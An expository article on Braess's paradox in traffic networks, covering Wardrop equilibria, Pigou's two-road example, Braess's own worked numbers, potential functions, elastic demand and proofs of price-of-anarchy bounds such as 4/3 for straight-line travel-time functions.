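# Braess's paradox: why a new road can slow every driver, and what happens when taking it costs drivers their reputation

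## How traffic is modelled as a game

Braess's paradox is that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey, even though each driver still takes the quickest route available. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in 1968. The work was inspired by a seminar in Münster the year before, when he was 29 and unaware of existing transport research (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005, *Preface to “On a Paradox of Traffic Planning”*). Traffic engineers and economists took up the result, and later so did computer scientists, because messages on the internet share cables much as cars share roads.

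Braess's paradox concerns drivers who choose their own routes and care only about their own travel time. Drivers who also care what others think of their route, or about the delay they cause, may choose differently, which can change the pattern the traffic settles into. Both cases can be analysed with the same few ideas, most of which are older than Braess's paper.

### Links, routes and travel times

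A link is a stretch of road between two junctions, and a route is a chain of links from start to destination. Demand is the number of drivers who make the trip. Braess held demand fixed, so the same drivers set out however slow the roads become. This assumption suits a morning commute better than a shopping trip, which people can put off.

The cost function of a link, which computer scientists call a latency function, gives the travel time on that link for a given number of drivers. Some links take 45 minutes regardless of traffic, like a wide road far below capacity. Others slow down as they fill. If a link takes (drivers/100) minutes, 1,000 drivers need 10 minutes each and 4,000 need 40.

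Travel time rises with traffic because vehicles get in each other's way. The British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, traced much of this to overtaking. Drivers want to travel at different speeds, and the number of overtakings they would like to make grows with the square of the flow. The chances to overtake shrink at the same time, so fast cars sit behind slow ones. Wardrop fitted a formula to measurements from central London, where q is the flow in vehicles per hour and w the width of the street in feet:

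speed in miles per hour = 31 − (q + 430) / (3(w − 6)), but never more than 24.

On a 40-foot street, this means traffic moves at 24 miles per hour until the flow reaches about 280 vehicles an hour. Above that, each additional 100 or so vehicles an hour lowers the speed by roughly 1 mile per hour. At 1,200 vehicles an hour the speed is 15 miles per hour, so a mile takes 4 minutes instead of 2½.

The formula covers only cars in motion, so time spent waiting at junctions must be added. Wardrop worked out the delay of 2,000 vehicles arriving at random at a traffic light. When traffic was below about half the light's capacity, the delay was close to that for evenly spaced traffic. Above that, cars arriving in chance bunches missed the green light and had to wait for the next one, and the average delay rose faster and faster.

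In Wardrop's formula, speed falls in a straight line as traffic grows, which he called a convenient accident, but travel time rises more and more steeply. On the same 40-foot street, the 920 vehicles that bring the speed down from 24 to 15 mph add 1½ minutes to each mile, and the next 510 add another 2. A straight-line travel-time function such as (drivers/100) minutes is therefore a simplification, reasonable over a limited range of traffic. Modellers usually make two more simplifications. They let the time on a link depend only on the drivers on that link, which ignores cross-traffic at junctions, and they describe a steady period rather than the build-up of a rush hour.

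### Where the traffic settles

Each driver picks a route, and their travel time depends on the routes other drivers pick. This makes route choice a game in the mathematical sense, because each player has options and each player's result depends on everyone's choices.

Wardrop proposed a condition for how such traffic settles, which researchers now call the user equilibrium: all routes in use take equal time, and no unused route is quicker. If one route took 50 minutes and another 40, some drivers would switch to the quicker one, slowing it and speeding up the other until the times matched. No driver could then save time by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Wardrop thought the condition likely in practice but could not test it, because nobody had yet studied a road network in enough detail.

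He also described a different goal, the system optimum, which is the spread of traffic that makes the average journey time as small as possible. With fixed demand, this also minimises the total journey time. A controller who could assign every car to a route would aim for the system optimum, but nothing steers drivers towards it when they choose their own routes.

Drivers care about more than time. Wardrop mentioned comfort and the state of the road, but left them out as too hard to allow for. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) counted money, time, risk and the nuisance of congestion as the inconveniences of a trip. They argued that a driver who chooses consistently gives each a definite value, even if he could not state it, so one can add them all up in a single unit, such as money or minutes.

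### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, before the user equilibrium and the system optimum had been defined, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in which they differ. His example, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*, has carts on two roads and no numbers. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) quotes the whole passage. Pigou wrote that traffic left to itself would spread until the "trouble" of driving, which he did not specify, was equal on both roads. He added that moving a few carts off one road might greatly relieve those who stayed there and barely burden the other, and that a well-judged tax could bring this about. He meant the example to support a general claim about industries with rising costs, and dropped it from later editions after the economist Frank Knight showed that it did not. Transport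 economists revived it in the 1950s as a model of actual roads.

In the version now in use, one road always takes 1 hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if all do. The second road never takes more than an hour, so nobody has a reason to prefer the first. If there are 4,000 drivers, all of them take the second road and each spends 1 hour. The empty road would also take an hour, so no driver would save time by switching, and the condition for user equilibrium holds.

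Now send 2,000 drivers down each road. Those on the first still need 60 minutes, and those on the second need 30, so the average is 45. No other split does better. With a share x on the second road the average time in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¾. Compared with the equilibrium no one is worse off and half the drivers save 30 minutes. But the even split does not last, because every driver on the first road could save almost half an hour by changing over.

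Drivers who switch to the second road consider only their own travel time. Each additional car on that road lengthens the trip by 1/4,000 of an hour, or 0.9 seconds. This is negligible for any one driver, but when the road is full, it delays 3,999 others, who together lose almost exactly an hour. This loss is the external delay, the total extra time that one driver's presence on a link causes the other drivers there. It equals the number of drivers on the link multiplied by the rise in travel time that one more of them causes. The last driver onto the second road therefore adds about two hours to total travel time, one of his own and one of other people's, whereas taking the first road would have added only one.

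When a share x of drivers takes the second road, each of them spends x hours on it and delays the others by a combined x hours. The sum, 2x, equals the first road's one hour at x = ½, which is again the system optimum. The same rule holds for whole networks. *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955), a RAND Corporation report that became a book in 1956, describes the system optimum as the spread of traffic at which a driver's own time plus the delay to others is the same on all used routes between two places, and no higher than on any unused route.

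A toll equal to the external delay therefore leads drivers to choose the optimum voluntarily. In Pigou's example, the toll on the second road should be worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. Together with the 30-minute drive, this makes the second road equivalent to the hour-long first road, so an even split is stable. The drivers are no better off, since each still bears the equivalent of an hour. Whoever collects the toll receives the value of the 1,000 hours saved. Knight had noticed that a private owner of the second road would set the same toll to maximize profit. If the owner charges the equivalent of t hours, drivers take the road until x + t = 1, and the revenue x(1 − x) is largest at x = ½.

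Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's main achievement was to show that selfish drivers collectively minimise a quantity other than total time, according to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004). This quantity is the sum, over all links, of the area under each link's cost function from zero to the number of drivers on it. The user equilibrium is the distribution of drivers that makes this sum smallest. For Pigou's two roads the sum is 1 − x + x²/2, which is smallest at x = 1, with everyone on the second road. The total time is 1 − x + x². An additional driver on the second road increases x² by his own time plus the delay he causes others, but increases x²/2 only by his own time.

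The price of anarchy measures the loss as the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total travel time at the system optimum. In Pigou's example it is 4,000 hours divided by 3,000 hours, or 4/3. A value of 1 would mean that selfish choice adds no travel time. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou renamed it in 2001, according to the lecture slides *Price of Anarchy* (2014).

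Pigou's roads also show how widening a road can fail to help. Suppose the second road were narrower and took 2x hours. Half the drivers would use it, and both roads would take an hour. If it were then widened to take x hours, the remaining drivers would move onto it until it again took an hour. The widening would save no one any time, an effect McDonald discusses as the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, but it would not harm anyone either. For a new road to do harm, the routes must share links, as they do in Braess's network of four links and a shortcut.

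### Countless drivers or a finite number

A driver who adds 0.9 seconds to a trip can safely ignore his own effect on it. Theorists take this to the limit in a nonatomic game, which has infinitely many drivers, each too small to affect any travel time. Beckmann and McGuire likewise assumed that the ordinary road user takes traffic conditions as given, with exceptions such as a large trucking firm near its own terminal or an army on the move. Most theorems about selfish routing assume infinitely many drivers because the calculus is then exact and, in models like Pigou's, all equilibria have the same total travel time.

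Experimenters cannot recruit countless drivers, so their games have a finite number of players. Theorists call such games atomic. In an atomic game, a player who moves to a link makes it slower for himself as well. Put two drivers on Pigou's roads, so that the second road takes half an hour for one and an hour for both. If both use it, neither gains by leaving. If only one uses it, the other spends an hour on the first road and would still spend an hour if he switched. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the second is the system optimum. Feige (2024), in *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*, also finds that the equilibria of Pigou's example differ in total travel time when the number of drivers is finite, but not when the drivers are countless. The definition of the price of anarchy therefore has to specify the worst equilibrium.

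The gap closes as the number of drivers grows. The table gives average travel times in minutes. The distributions of drivers across routes in its second and third columns are both equilibria.

| Drivers | All on the second road | All but one on the second road | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | 48.75 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 | 54.6 | 45 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 59.985 | 45 |

Assuming countless drivers makes a negligible difference when modelling a city's traffic, but it matters for a handful of people in a laboratory. A small group can have more than one equilibrium, so a group that does better than the countless-driver model predicts may have reached the better one.

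The American economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every game of this type with finitely many players has at least one equilibrium in which each player uses a single route. His proof replaces the areas under the cost functions with a sum. Each link contributes its travel time with one driver on it, plus its travel time with two, and so on up to the number of drivers using it. When one driver switches routes, the sum changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. Every switch that saves a driver time therefore lowers the sum, and since there are only finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, such switches must end in an equilibrium.

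The argument assumes that drivers switch routes one at a time. If many leave a slow route at once, they can overshoot and slow the other route, and Rosenthal's theorem does not guarantee that drivers who choose simultaneously, as real commuters do, will reach the equilibrium. The bounds on the loss also differ between the two models. For straight-line cost functions, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) puts the highest possible price of anarchy at 4/3 with infinitely many drivers and 5/2 with finitely many.

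## The proof: how one added road slows every driver

Braess claimed only that a new road can slow every driver, so one example is enough to prove it. The example in his 1968 paper takes a few lines of arithmetic. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated the paper from German into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

### Braess's own numbers

Two routes lead from the start to the destination, and each has two links. On each route, one link takes 10x when x units of traffic use it, so it is fast when empty but slows quickly as traffic grows. The other takes 50 + x, so it is slow even when empty, but traffic adds little to the time. The 10x link comes first on the first route and last on the second. Braess then adds a one-way link that takes 10 + x and runs from the midpoint of the first route to the midpoint of the second. A driver who takes it uses both 10x links and avoids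 both slow ones. Braess left the units of traffic and time unspecified.

Suppose 6 units of traffic make the trip. Without the fifth link, 3 units take each route and every driver needs 30 + 53 = 83. The link is empty when it opens, so the first driver to try it needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70. Braess notes in later lecture slides, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, that the link "looks very favorable" at this point because it saves 13. Other drivers follow, and the traffic settles when each of the three routes carries 2 units. Both 10x links then carry 4 units and take 40. The old routes take 40 + 52 = 92, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. No driver can save time by switching, and everyone needs 9 more than before the link opened.

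The 1968 paper also works out the cases of 2 and 20 units, where the new link does no harm.

| Units of traffic | Time without the fifth link | Time with it | Share of drivers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 | all |
| 6 | 83 | 92 | one third |
| 20 | 160 | 160 | none |

Braess wrote that the equilibrium is also optimal at 2 and at 20 units of traffic. He called a traffic pattern optimal if it makes the slowest driver's time as short as possible, whereas the system optimum minimises the average time. The two standards usually agree in his example, but they differ slightly at 2 units. Sending about 15% of the drivers over the old routes would lower the average from 52 to 51.7, but those drivers would need almost 69. Braess doubted that anyone could be asked to accept a long drive for the sake of the average. Under his standard, no driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium.

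At the Münster seminar, a mathematician named Knödel had presented an algorithm for predicting traffic. Braess had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics, and he later considered himself lucky not to have known the earlier research. His paper ends with a warning about a recently proposed method of calculation, which adds traffic to the network in small portions and sends each one down the route that is quickest at that moment. With 20 units of traffic, the early portions take the new link because the roads are still empty, and the method never moves them. However small the portions, about 3.6 units stay on a route that nobody uses at equilibrium.

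### The same effect with 4,000 drivers

Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* works through a simpler version in which only two links get slower with traffic. In it, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. Start–A and B–End each take one minute for every 100 drivers on the link, while A–End and Start–B always take 45 minutes. Tittel pictures two cities on opposite sides of a mountain. City streets clog, while the long road around the mountain has room for everyone. Drivers either cross the first city and then take the long road, or take the long road and then cross the second city.

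With 2,000 drivers on each route, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would be the 2,001st on the other one and would need 65.01 minutes, so nobody switches.

Now a tunnel, the shortcut, opens from A to B. It takes 0 minutes however many drivers use it. The first driver to take it crosses both cities and skips the long road. His trip takes 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, almost 25 minutes less than before. Other drivers notice and begin to switch. The table shows the traffic as they leave the two old routes in equal numbers.

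| Drivers taking the shortcut | Minutes on an old route | Minutes via the shortcut | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 80 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

The shortcut is quicker in every row, so drivers keep switching until none remain on the old routes. Everyone then needs 80 minutes, 15 more than before the tunnel opened. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Every driver who takes the shortcut crosses both cities, which slows those still on the old routes, and they eventually switch to lose less time.

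A controller who could assign every car to a route could use the tunnel to lower the average travel time. The average is lowest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers take the tunnel. Those 500 would need 45 minutes each, and the other 3,500 would need 67.5. But Braess judged traffic by the slowest driver's time, which is lowest when no one uses the tunnel.

### Why nobody avoids the shortcut

A driver who takes the shortcut swaps a 45-minute link for one whose time in minutes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. With 4,000 drivers, that link never takes more than 40 minutes, so the shortcut saves at least 5 minutes whatever the other drivers do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. *D3C* (2020), a paper on learning in groups of artificial agents, uses the same test to generate random networks that have the paradox. Its networks have four drivers, and the fixed time on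 each old link must exceed four times the delay that one driver adds to the link replacing it.

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a version in which two congestible links each take x hours when a share x of the drivers uses them, two other links take 1 hour each, and the shortcut takes no time. The route through the shortcut is never slower than an old route, and it is faster unless all the other drivers already take it, in which case the times are equal. Once everyone takes it, the trip has gone from 1½ hours to 2.

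Economists and computer scientists often compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. In the version Wolitzky uses in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games* (2022), betrayal always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. The last driver onto the shortcut is in much the same position. He saves 5 minutes but delays 3,999 others by a hundredth of a minute each, about 40 minutes in all. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) extends the comparison to the public goods game, in which people contribute too little because everyone shares the benefit of each contribution.

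The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is inexact. Every betrayal there lowers the sum of the payoffs, but the first driver through the tunnel saves 25 minutes and delays the others by a combined 20, so total travel time falls. Each additional driver who follows saves less and delays the others more. The two amounts are equal at 500 drivers, so the system optimum puts 500 in the tunnel.

The number of players also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can noticeably help the other, but a driver who gives up the shortcut loses 5 minutes and saves each of the others only about half a second. A group of 1,000 drivers could give up the shortcut without losing time. If they split evenly between the two old routes, their trips would still take 80 minutes, and the other 3,000 drivers' trips would take 70. Any larger group that split evenly would save time, although each member would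 save more by breaking the agreement.

The paradox can occur even when the best route depends on what other drivers do. In Braess's own network, if all 6 units of traffic took the new route, each trip would take 60 + 16 + 60 = 136, and a driver who switched to another route would take only 110. Traffic therefore settles across all three routes, where each trip takes 92, compared with 83 without the new road.

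### How much traffic the paradox needs

Braess's three cases suggest that the added road slows drivers only when traffic is moderate, and the 4,000-driver example shows why. Suppose N drivers make the trip. Without the shortcut, they split evenly between the two routes, and each driver needs N/200 + 45 minutes.

Everyone takes the shortcut when there are fewer than 4,500 drivers, because a congestible link carrying all N drivers is still quicker than the 45-minute link. Each trip then uses two congestible links and takes N/50 minutes, compared with N/200 + 45 minutes without the shortcut. The shortcut therefore makes everyone's trip longer when N exceeds 3,000 and shorter when N is below 3,000.

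Above 4,500 drivers, some go back to the old routes. All three routes are then in use and must take equal time, which happens only if each congestible link takes exactly 45 minutes. The trip takes 90 minutes, and it stays at 90 as traffic grows because each additional driver causes another to leave the shortcut. With N drivers in total, 9,000 − N take the shortcut. At 9,000 drivers nobody takes it, and the trip would take 90 minutes without it too. Above 9,000, a congestible link takes longer than 45 minutes even when the drivers split evenly, so nobody takes the shortcut, which uses two of them.

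| Drivers | Minutes without the shortcut | Minutes with it | Drivers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The shortcut does the most harm at 4,500 drivers, when the trip takes 4/3 as long as it would without it. No added road can cause a larger proportional slowdown in a network where travel time on each road is a straight-line function of traffic.

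Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that Braess's network also has an intermediate range of demand outside which the paradox cannot occur. Zverovich and Avineri, in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, derived the range again from a more general theorem. Let the two congestible links take cx, the two slow links F + dx and the shortcut S + ex. The paradox then occurs exactly when

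2(F − S) / (3c + 2e − d) < traffic < 2(F − S) / (c − d).

For the 4,000-driver example, this gives a range from 90/0.03 = 3,000 to 90/0.01 = 9,000 drivers. For Braess's numbers, the range is from 80/31 to 80/9, or about 2.58 to 8.89 units, so his cases of 2, 6 and 20 units fall below, inside and above it. The added time is largest at about 3.6 units, where the trip goes from 70 to 86, so his 6-unit case is not the worst.

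The formula also implies two conditions on the cost functions. F must exceed S, so that the shortcut attracts drivers when the roads are quiet. And c must exceed d, so the links that the shortcut brings everybody onto must clog faster than the links it lets them skip. Otherwise, drivers would be moving from roads that clog easily to roads that clog less.

The paradox depends on the order of the links as well as their speeds. Suppose both congestible links led out of Start and both slow links led into End. Drivers would take equally long to reach A and B, so a road between them would help no one and would stay empty. Zverovich and Avineri prove that the paradox cannot occur in this network at any level of traffic.

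Real roads rarely come in matching pairs. For five links with unrelated straight-line cost functions, Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, give the conditions for the paradox to occur at some level of traffic. One concerns how steeply travel time rises on each link. The slopes of the two links on the shortcut route, multiplied together, must exceed the product of the slopes of the two links it bypasses. The other two conditions concern fixed times. Let s₁ be the fixed time that drivers save by going from Start to B through A, and s₂ the fixed time they save by going from A to End through B. Then both of these sums must be positive:

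slope(Start–A) · s₂ + slope(A–End) · s₁

slope(Start–B) · s₂ + slope(B–End) · s₁

One of the savings may be negative if the other is large enough, so the new road can cause the paradox even if it is a detour for drivers on one of the old routes.

With unequal links the harm may also be slight. Zverovich and Avineri reduce a network of eleven links to Braess's five by adding up the links along each stretch. In this network the paradox occurs between 0.93 and 8.59 units of traffic. The new connection cuts the trip from 50.2 to 36.0 at half a unit of traffic, but lengthens it only from 134.8 to 136.6 at 5 units.

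The same road can therefore speed drivers up, slow them down and then go unused in a single morning as traffic builds. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, describe a 2007 model in which demand on Braess's network rises steadily and traffic passes through all three phases. They also report Anna Nagurney's 2010 proof that, in any network where the paradox occurs, a large enough increase in demand ends it because drivers stop using the new route.

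Charging drivers for the delay they cause prevents the harm, but it does not always make the new road worth having, as Pas and Principio point out. In the example with N drivers, a controller would put 4,500 − N of them on the shortcut once there are more than 2,250. Between 3,000 and 4,500 drivers, a shortcut that harms selfish drivers could still save time under the right tolls. From 4,500 drivers up, the best tolls would keep everyone off it. The best tolls also keep the new link empty in Braess's network at 6 units, where Nagurney and Nagurney charge 30 on each 10x link, 3 on each slow link, and nothing on the new link.

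### What the drivers minimise together

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had shown that selfish drivers minimise the sum of the areas under the links' cost functions, which Roughgarden calls the potential. Braess independently found the same minimisation in 1968 and used it to prove that an equilibrium always exists when travel times rise continuously with traffic.

Wolitzky describes the quantity as the total delay if drivers entered each link one after another and each was slowed only by those ahead. On a link that takes (drivers/100) minutes, the first of 2,000 drivers would need almost no time and the last would need 20 minutes. Their times add up to about 20,000 minutes, half of the 40,000 the drivers actually spend there. On a 45-minute link the order makes no difference, so the sum equals the time they actually spend.

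When each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, the potential therefore includes all of the fixed time but only half of the time due to congestion. The totals for the 4,000 drivers, in minutes, are as follows.

| | Fixed time | Time due to congestion | Total travel time | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortcut | 180,000 | 80,000 | 260,000 | 220,000 |
| With the shortcut | 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

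The shortcut removes 180,000 minutes of fixed time and adds 240,000 minutes of congestion, so total travel time rises by 60,000 minutes. The potential includes only half of the added congestion, or 120,000 minutes, so it falls by 60,000.

Adding up the switches one driver at a time gives the same figures. As in Rosenthal's proof, each driver who switches lowers the potential by exactly the time he saves. The savings fall evenly from 25 minutes for the first driver to 5 for the last, an average of 15, for a total of 60,000 minutes across 4,000 drivers. The delay each switch causes to other drivers grows from 20 minutes to 40, an average of 30, for a total of 120,000 minutes. Each driver saved time by switching, but the delays they caused added up to twice the time they saved.

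A new road can never raise the minimum potential, because the old spread of traffic is still possible after the road opens, as Lu and Miller (2026) explain in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*. In Braess's network the minimum falls from 399 to 386, while total travel time rises from 498 to 552. Taguchi (1982), in *Braess' Paradox in a Two-Terminal Transportation Network*, credits J. D. Murchland, who introduced the paradox to English readers in 1970, with the remark that for this reason it is not really paradoxical. Drivers' choices minimise the potential, not total travel time, so nobody should expect total travel time to fall. In Taguchi's own example, with 5 units of traffic, the potential falls from 68.75 to 57.5 as each driver's time rises from 17.5 to 19.

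Similar reasoning shows that a new road is safe in two cases. If every link's travel time is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, the potential is exactly half the total travel time, so the two must fall together. Lu and Miller conclude that the paradox is impossible in this case. They also show that a new road running directly from start to destination never does harm, because the drivers who take it leave fewer on the old network, where trips never take longer with fewer drivers. Braess's fifth link is different because its users still travel on the old roads at both ends.

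The potential exists only if, as Braess specified, each driver delays the others on a link as much as they delay him. Trucks and cars break this symmetry, since a truck holds up a car more than a car holds up a truck, and the equilibrium then no longer minimises any such sum. This limits the explanation and the methods of calculation that rest on it, but the paradox can still occur.

### When drivers can stay at home

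So far, the same number of drivers have set out however long the trip takes. If some of them give up the trip when it gets slower, the shortcut adds less time. Suppose that 50 of the 4,000 drivers stay at home for every minute beyond 65. With the shortcut open, 3,625 drivers then set out and each takes 72.5 minutes, so the shortcut adds 7.5 minutes instead of 15. Some added time must remain, because if the trip went back to 65 minutes, all 4,000 drivers would set out again and each would take 80.

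Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, studied this effect in Braess's original network. He assumed that the longest time travellers will accept for a trip falls in a straight line as the number of trips grows, from 180 for the first trip to zero at 6 units. Adding the fifth link reduces the number of trips from 3.66 units to 3.33 and raises the time per trip from 70.14 to 80.00. Total travel time still rises, from about 257 to 267, despite the 9% drop in trips.

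Planners usually worry that a new road will attract traffic by making travel quicker. Levinson points out that the same demand curve works in both directions, so a new road that raises the equilibrium time must reduce the number of trips. To find out how often the link raises it, he kept Braess's cost functions and varied the two numbers that define the demand line over 143 combinations. The link raised travel time in 97 of them, and trips fell in all 97.

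Levinson reports more trips for the other 46 demand lines. In four of these, where travellers accept the longest times, demand is above 8.89 units under Braess's cost functions. Nobody uses the link at that level, so the number of trips should stay the same. In the remaining 42, demand without the link is below 2.58 units and the link saves time. The share of 97 in 143 depends on which demand lines Levinson chose to include. He presents it as a description of this one network and makes no claim about how common the paradox is.

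When the number of trips can change, travel time alone is not enough to judge whether a road has done harm. Nagurney and Nagurney cite work from 1994 by Hallefjord, Jörnsten and Storøy, who considered longer trips with fewer travellers a rather extreme case. They also counted a new road as a paradox if it lowers the social surplus, which is the value people get from their trips minus what the trips cost them.

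## Theorems on how large the loss can be

The shortcut in the 4,000-driver example lengthens the trip from 65 minutes to 80. Theorists have worked out exact limits on how large the loss can be in other networks, and these limits depend mainly on how steeply travel times rise with traffic.

The potential gives one limit on the loss. With straight-line cost functions, it omits only half of the time due to congestion, so it lies between half the total travel time and all of it. Total travel time at the user equilibrium is therefore at most twice the potential there. Selfish drivers minimise the potential, so it is no higher at the user equilibrium than at the system optimum, where it is at most the total travel time. This means that selfish choice can at most double total travel time compared with the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) gave this argument in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*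 and then lowered the limit from 2 to 4/3, which is the lowest possible because some networks reach it.

### The 4/3 bound and its proof

The theorem covers every network in which the travel time on each link has the form ax + b, where x is the number of drivers on the link and neither a nor b is negative. In these networks, total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the total at the system optimum, however many links, origins and destinations there are. The proof below is shorter than the original. It is the straight-line case of a proof that Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, credits to José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses.

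Let x be the number of drivers on a link at equilibrium and x* the number at the optimum, and let E and O be the corresponding total travel times.

Start by freezing the time on every link at its equilibrium value, so that it no longer depends on traffic. Every driver is already on a route that is quickest at these times, so no reassignment of drivers can lower the total. Moving everyone to their routes at the optimum therefore gives a total at least as high as E:

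E = sum of x · (ax + b) ≤ sum of x* · (ax + b)

The right-hand side overstates the optimum's travel time on any link that carries more traffic at equilibrium. It uses ax + b minutes per driver, but the drivers would really need only ax* + b. The overstatement on each link is

a · x* · (x − x*)

The numbers x* and x − x* add up to x, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The overstatement is therefore at most ax²/4. (If the optimum puts more drivers on the link, it is negative and the limit still holds.) Because b is not negative, ax²/4 is at most a quarter of x(ax + b), the time that drivers spend on the link at equilibrium. Over the whole network, the overstatement adds up to at most E/4, so

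E ≤ O + E/4, which means E ≤ (4/3) · O.

In the 4,000-driver example, the total travel time at equilibrium, E, is 320,000 minutes. At the optimum, 500 drivers take the shortcut and each congestible link carries 2,250 drivers. The total travel time, O, is then 258,750 minutes, an average of 64.69 per driver. The price of anarchy, E/O, is about 1.24.

The ratio falls short of 4/3 for two reasons. First, at the frozen times an old route takes 85 minutes and the shortcut takes 80, so moving 3,500 drivers to the old routes raises the total by 17,500 minutes. Second, the frozen times overstate the total at the optimum by 78,750 minutes, slightly less than the proof's upper bound of 80,000. With 4,500 drivers, both gaps are zero. All routes then take 90 minutes at equilibrium, and the optimum puts half as many drivers on each congestible link as the equilibrium does. The average time at the optimum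 is 67.5 minutes, so the ratio is 90/67.5 = 4/3.

The ratio is also 4/3 in Roughgarden's version of the network, where the shortcut raises everyone's time from 1½ hours to 2 and the optimum stays at 1½.

In their original proof, Roughgarden and Tardos route the traffic in two halves. With straight-line cost functions, halving the equilibrium traffic on every link gives the best possible routing for half the drivers. In the example, these 2,000 drivers all take the shortcut and need 80,000 minutes in total, a quarter of E. Each further driver then adds at least 80 minutes, the equilibrium travel time, to the total, counting the delay to others. The other 2,000 drivers therefore add at least 160,000 minutes, or half of E. Under any routing, all 4,000 drivers together need at least 240,000 minutes, three quarters of E.

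The theorem also applies to a mechanical device that Cohen and Horowitz described in 1991. A weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, just as closing the shortcut makes trips quicker. Force corresponds to traffic, and length to travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos conclude that, in any such device with a single weight, cutting strings or springs cannot raise the weight by more than a quarter of its original distance from the support.

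### Steeper cost functions

Pigou's two-road example shows why the loss grows when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. The first road always takes 1 hour, and the second takes xᵈ hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. Whatever d is, everyone takes the second road at equilibrium and needs an hour. But each driver on the full road delays the others by a combined d hours, so moving a few drivers to the first road helps the rest much more when d is large.

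At the optimum, a driver's own time plus the delay to others is the same on both roads. On the second road this sum is (d + 1)xᵈ hours, so its travel time at the optimum is 1/(d + 1) hours. Dividing the equilibrium's total time by the optimum's gives

price of anarchy = 1 / (1 − d · (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)).

| d | Share on the second road at the optimum | Minutes on the second road at the optimum | Average minutes at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
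|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 20 | 36.9 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 15 | 31.7 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 | 27.9 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.5 | 17.1 | 3.51 |

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that these values are the worst possible in any network whose cost functions are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. The row for d = 4 matters most for roads, because transport researchers often use cost functions with a fourth power. As d grows, the price of anarchy grows without limit, roughly like d divided by its natural logarithm, so no single bound can cover all cost functions.

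Queues are a useful case in between. A simple queue with capacity u causes a delay of 1/(u − x), which is small in light traffic and shoots up as x approaches u. If no link has a capacity below u and total traffic is at most R, the price of anarchy is at most

½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R))).

The upper bound on the ratio of total cost under selfish routing to the minimum possible total cost is about 1.2 when total traffic is half the smallest capacity, 2.1 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%. Selfish routing therefore does little harm in a network with plenty of spare capacity, even though the cost functions are very steep near capacity.

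Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if cost functions never fall as traffic grows, selfish drivers spend no more total time than twice as many optimally routed drivers would. In the example, 4,000 selfish drivers spend 320,000 minutes, and 8,000 optimally routed drivers would spend 680,000.

To prove this, suppose that no link could be faster than it is at equilibrium. Every route would then take at least the equilibrium time, so twice as many drivers would need at least 2E in total. On each link, this supposition adds at most the time that the equilibrium drivers spend there, or at most E over all links. Without the supposition, twice as many drivers therefore still need at least E. For links that behave like queues, doubling every capacity therefore helps at least as much as controlling every driver's route perfectly.

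### Why the shape of the network does not matter

The proof of the 4/3 bound works link by link. The only network-wide fact it uses is that drivers take their quickest routes, so it applies equally to a grid, a ring road or a city with thousands of origins and destinations.

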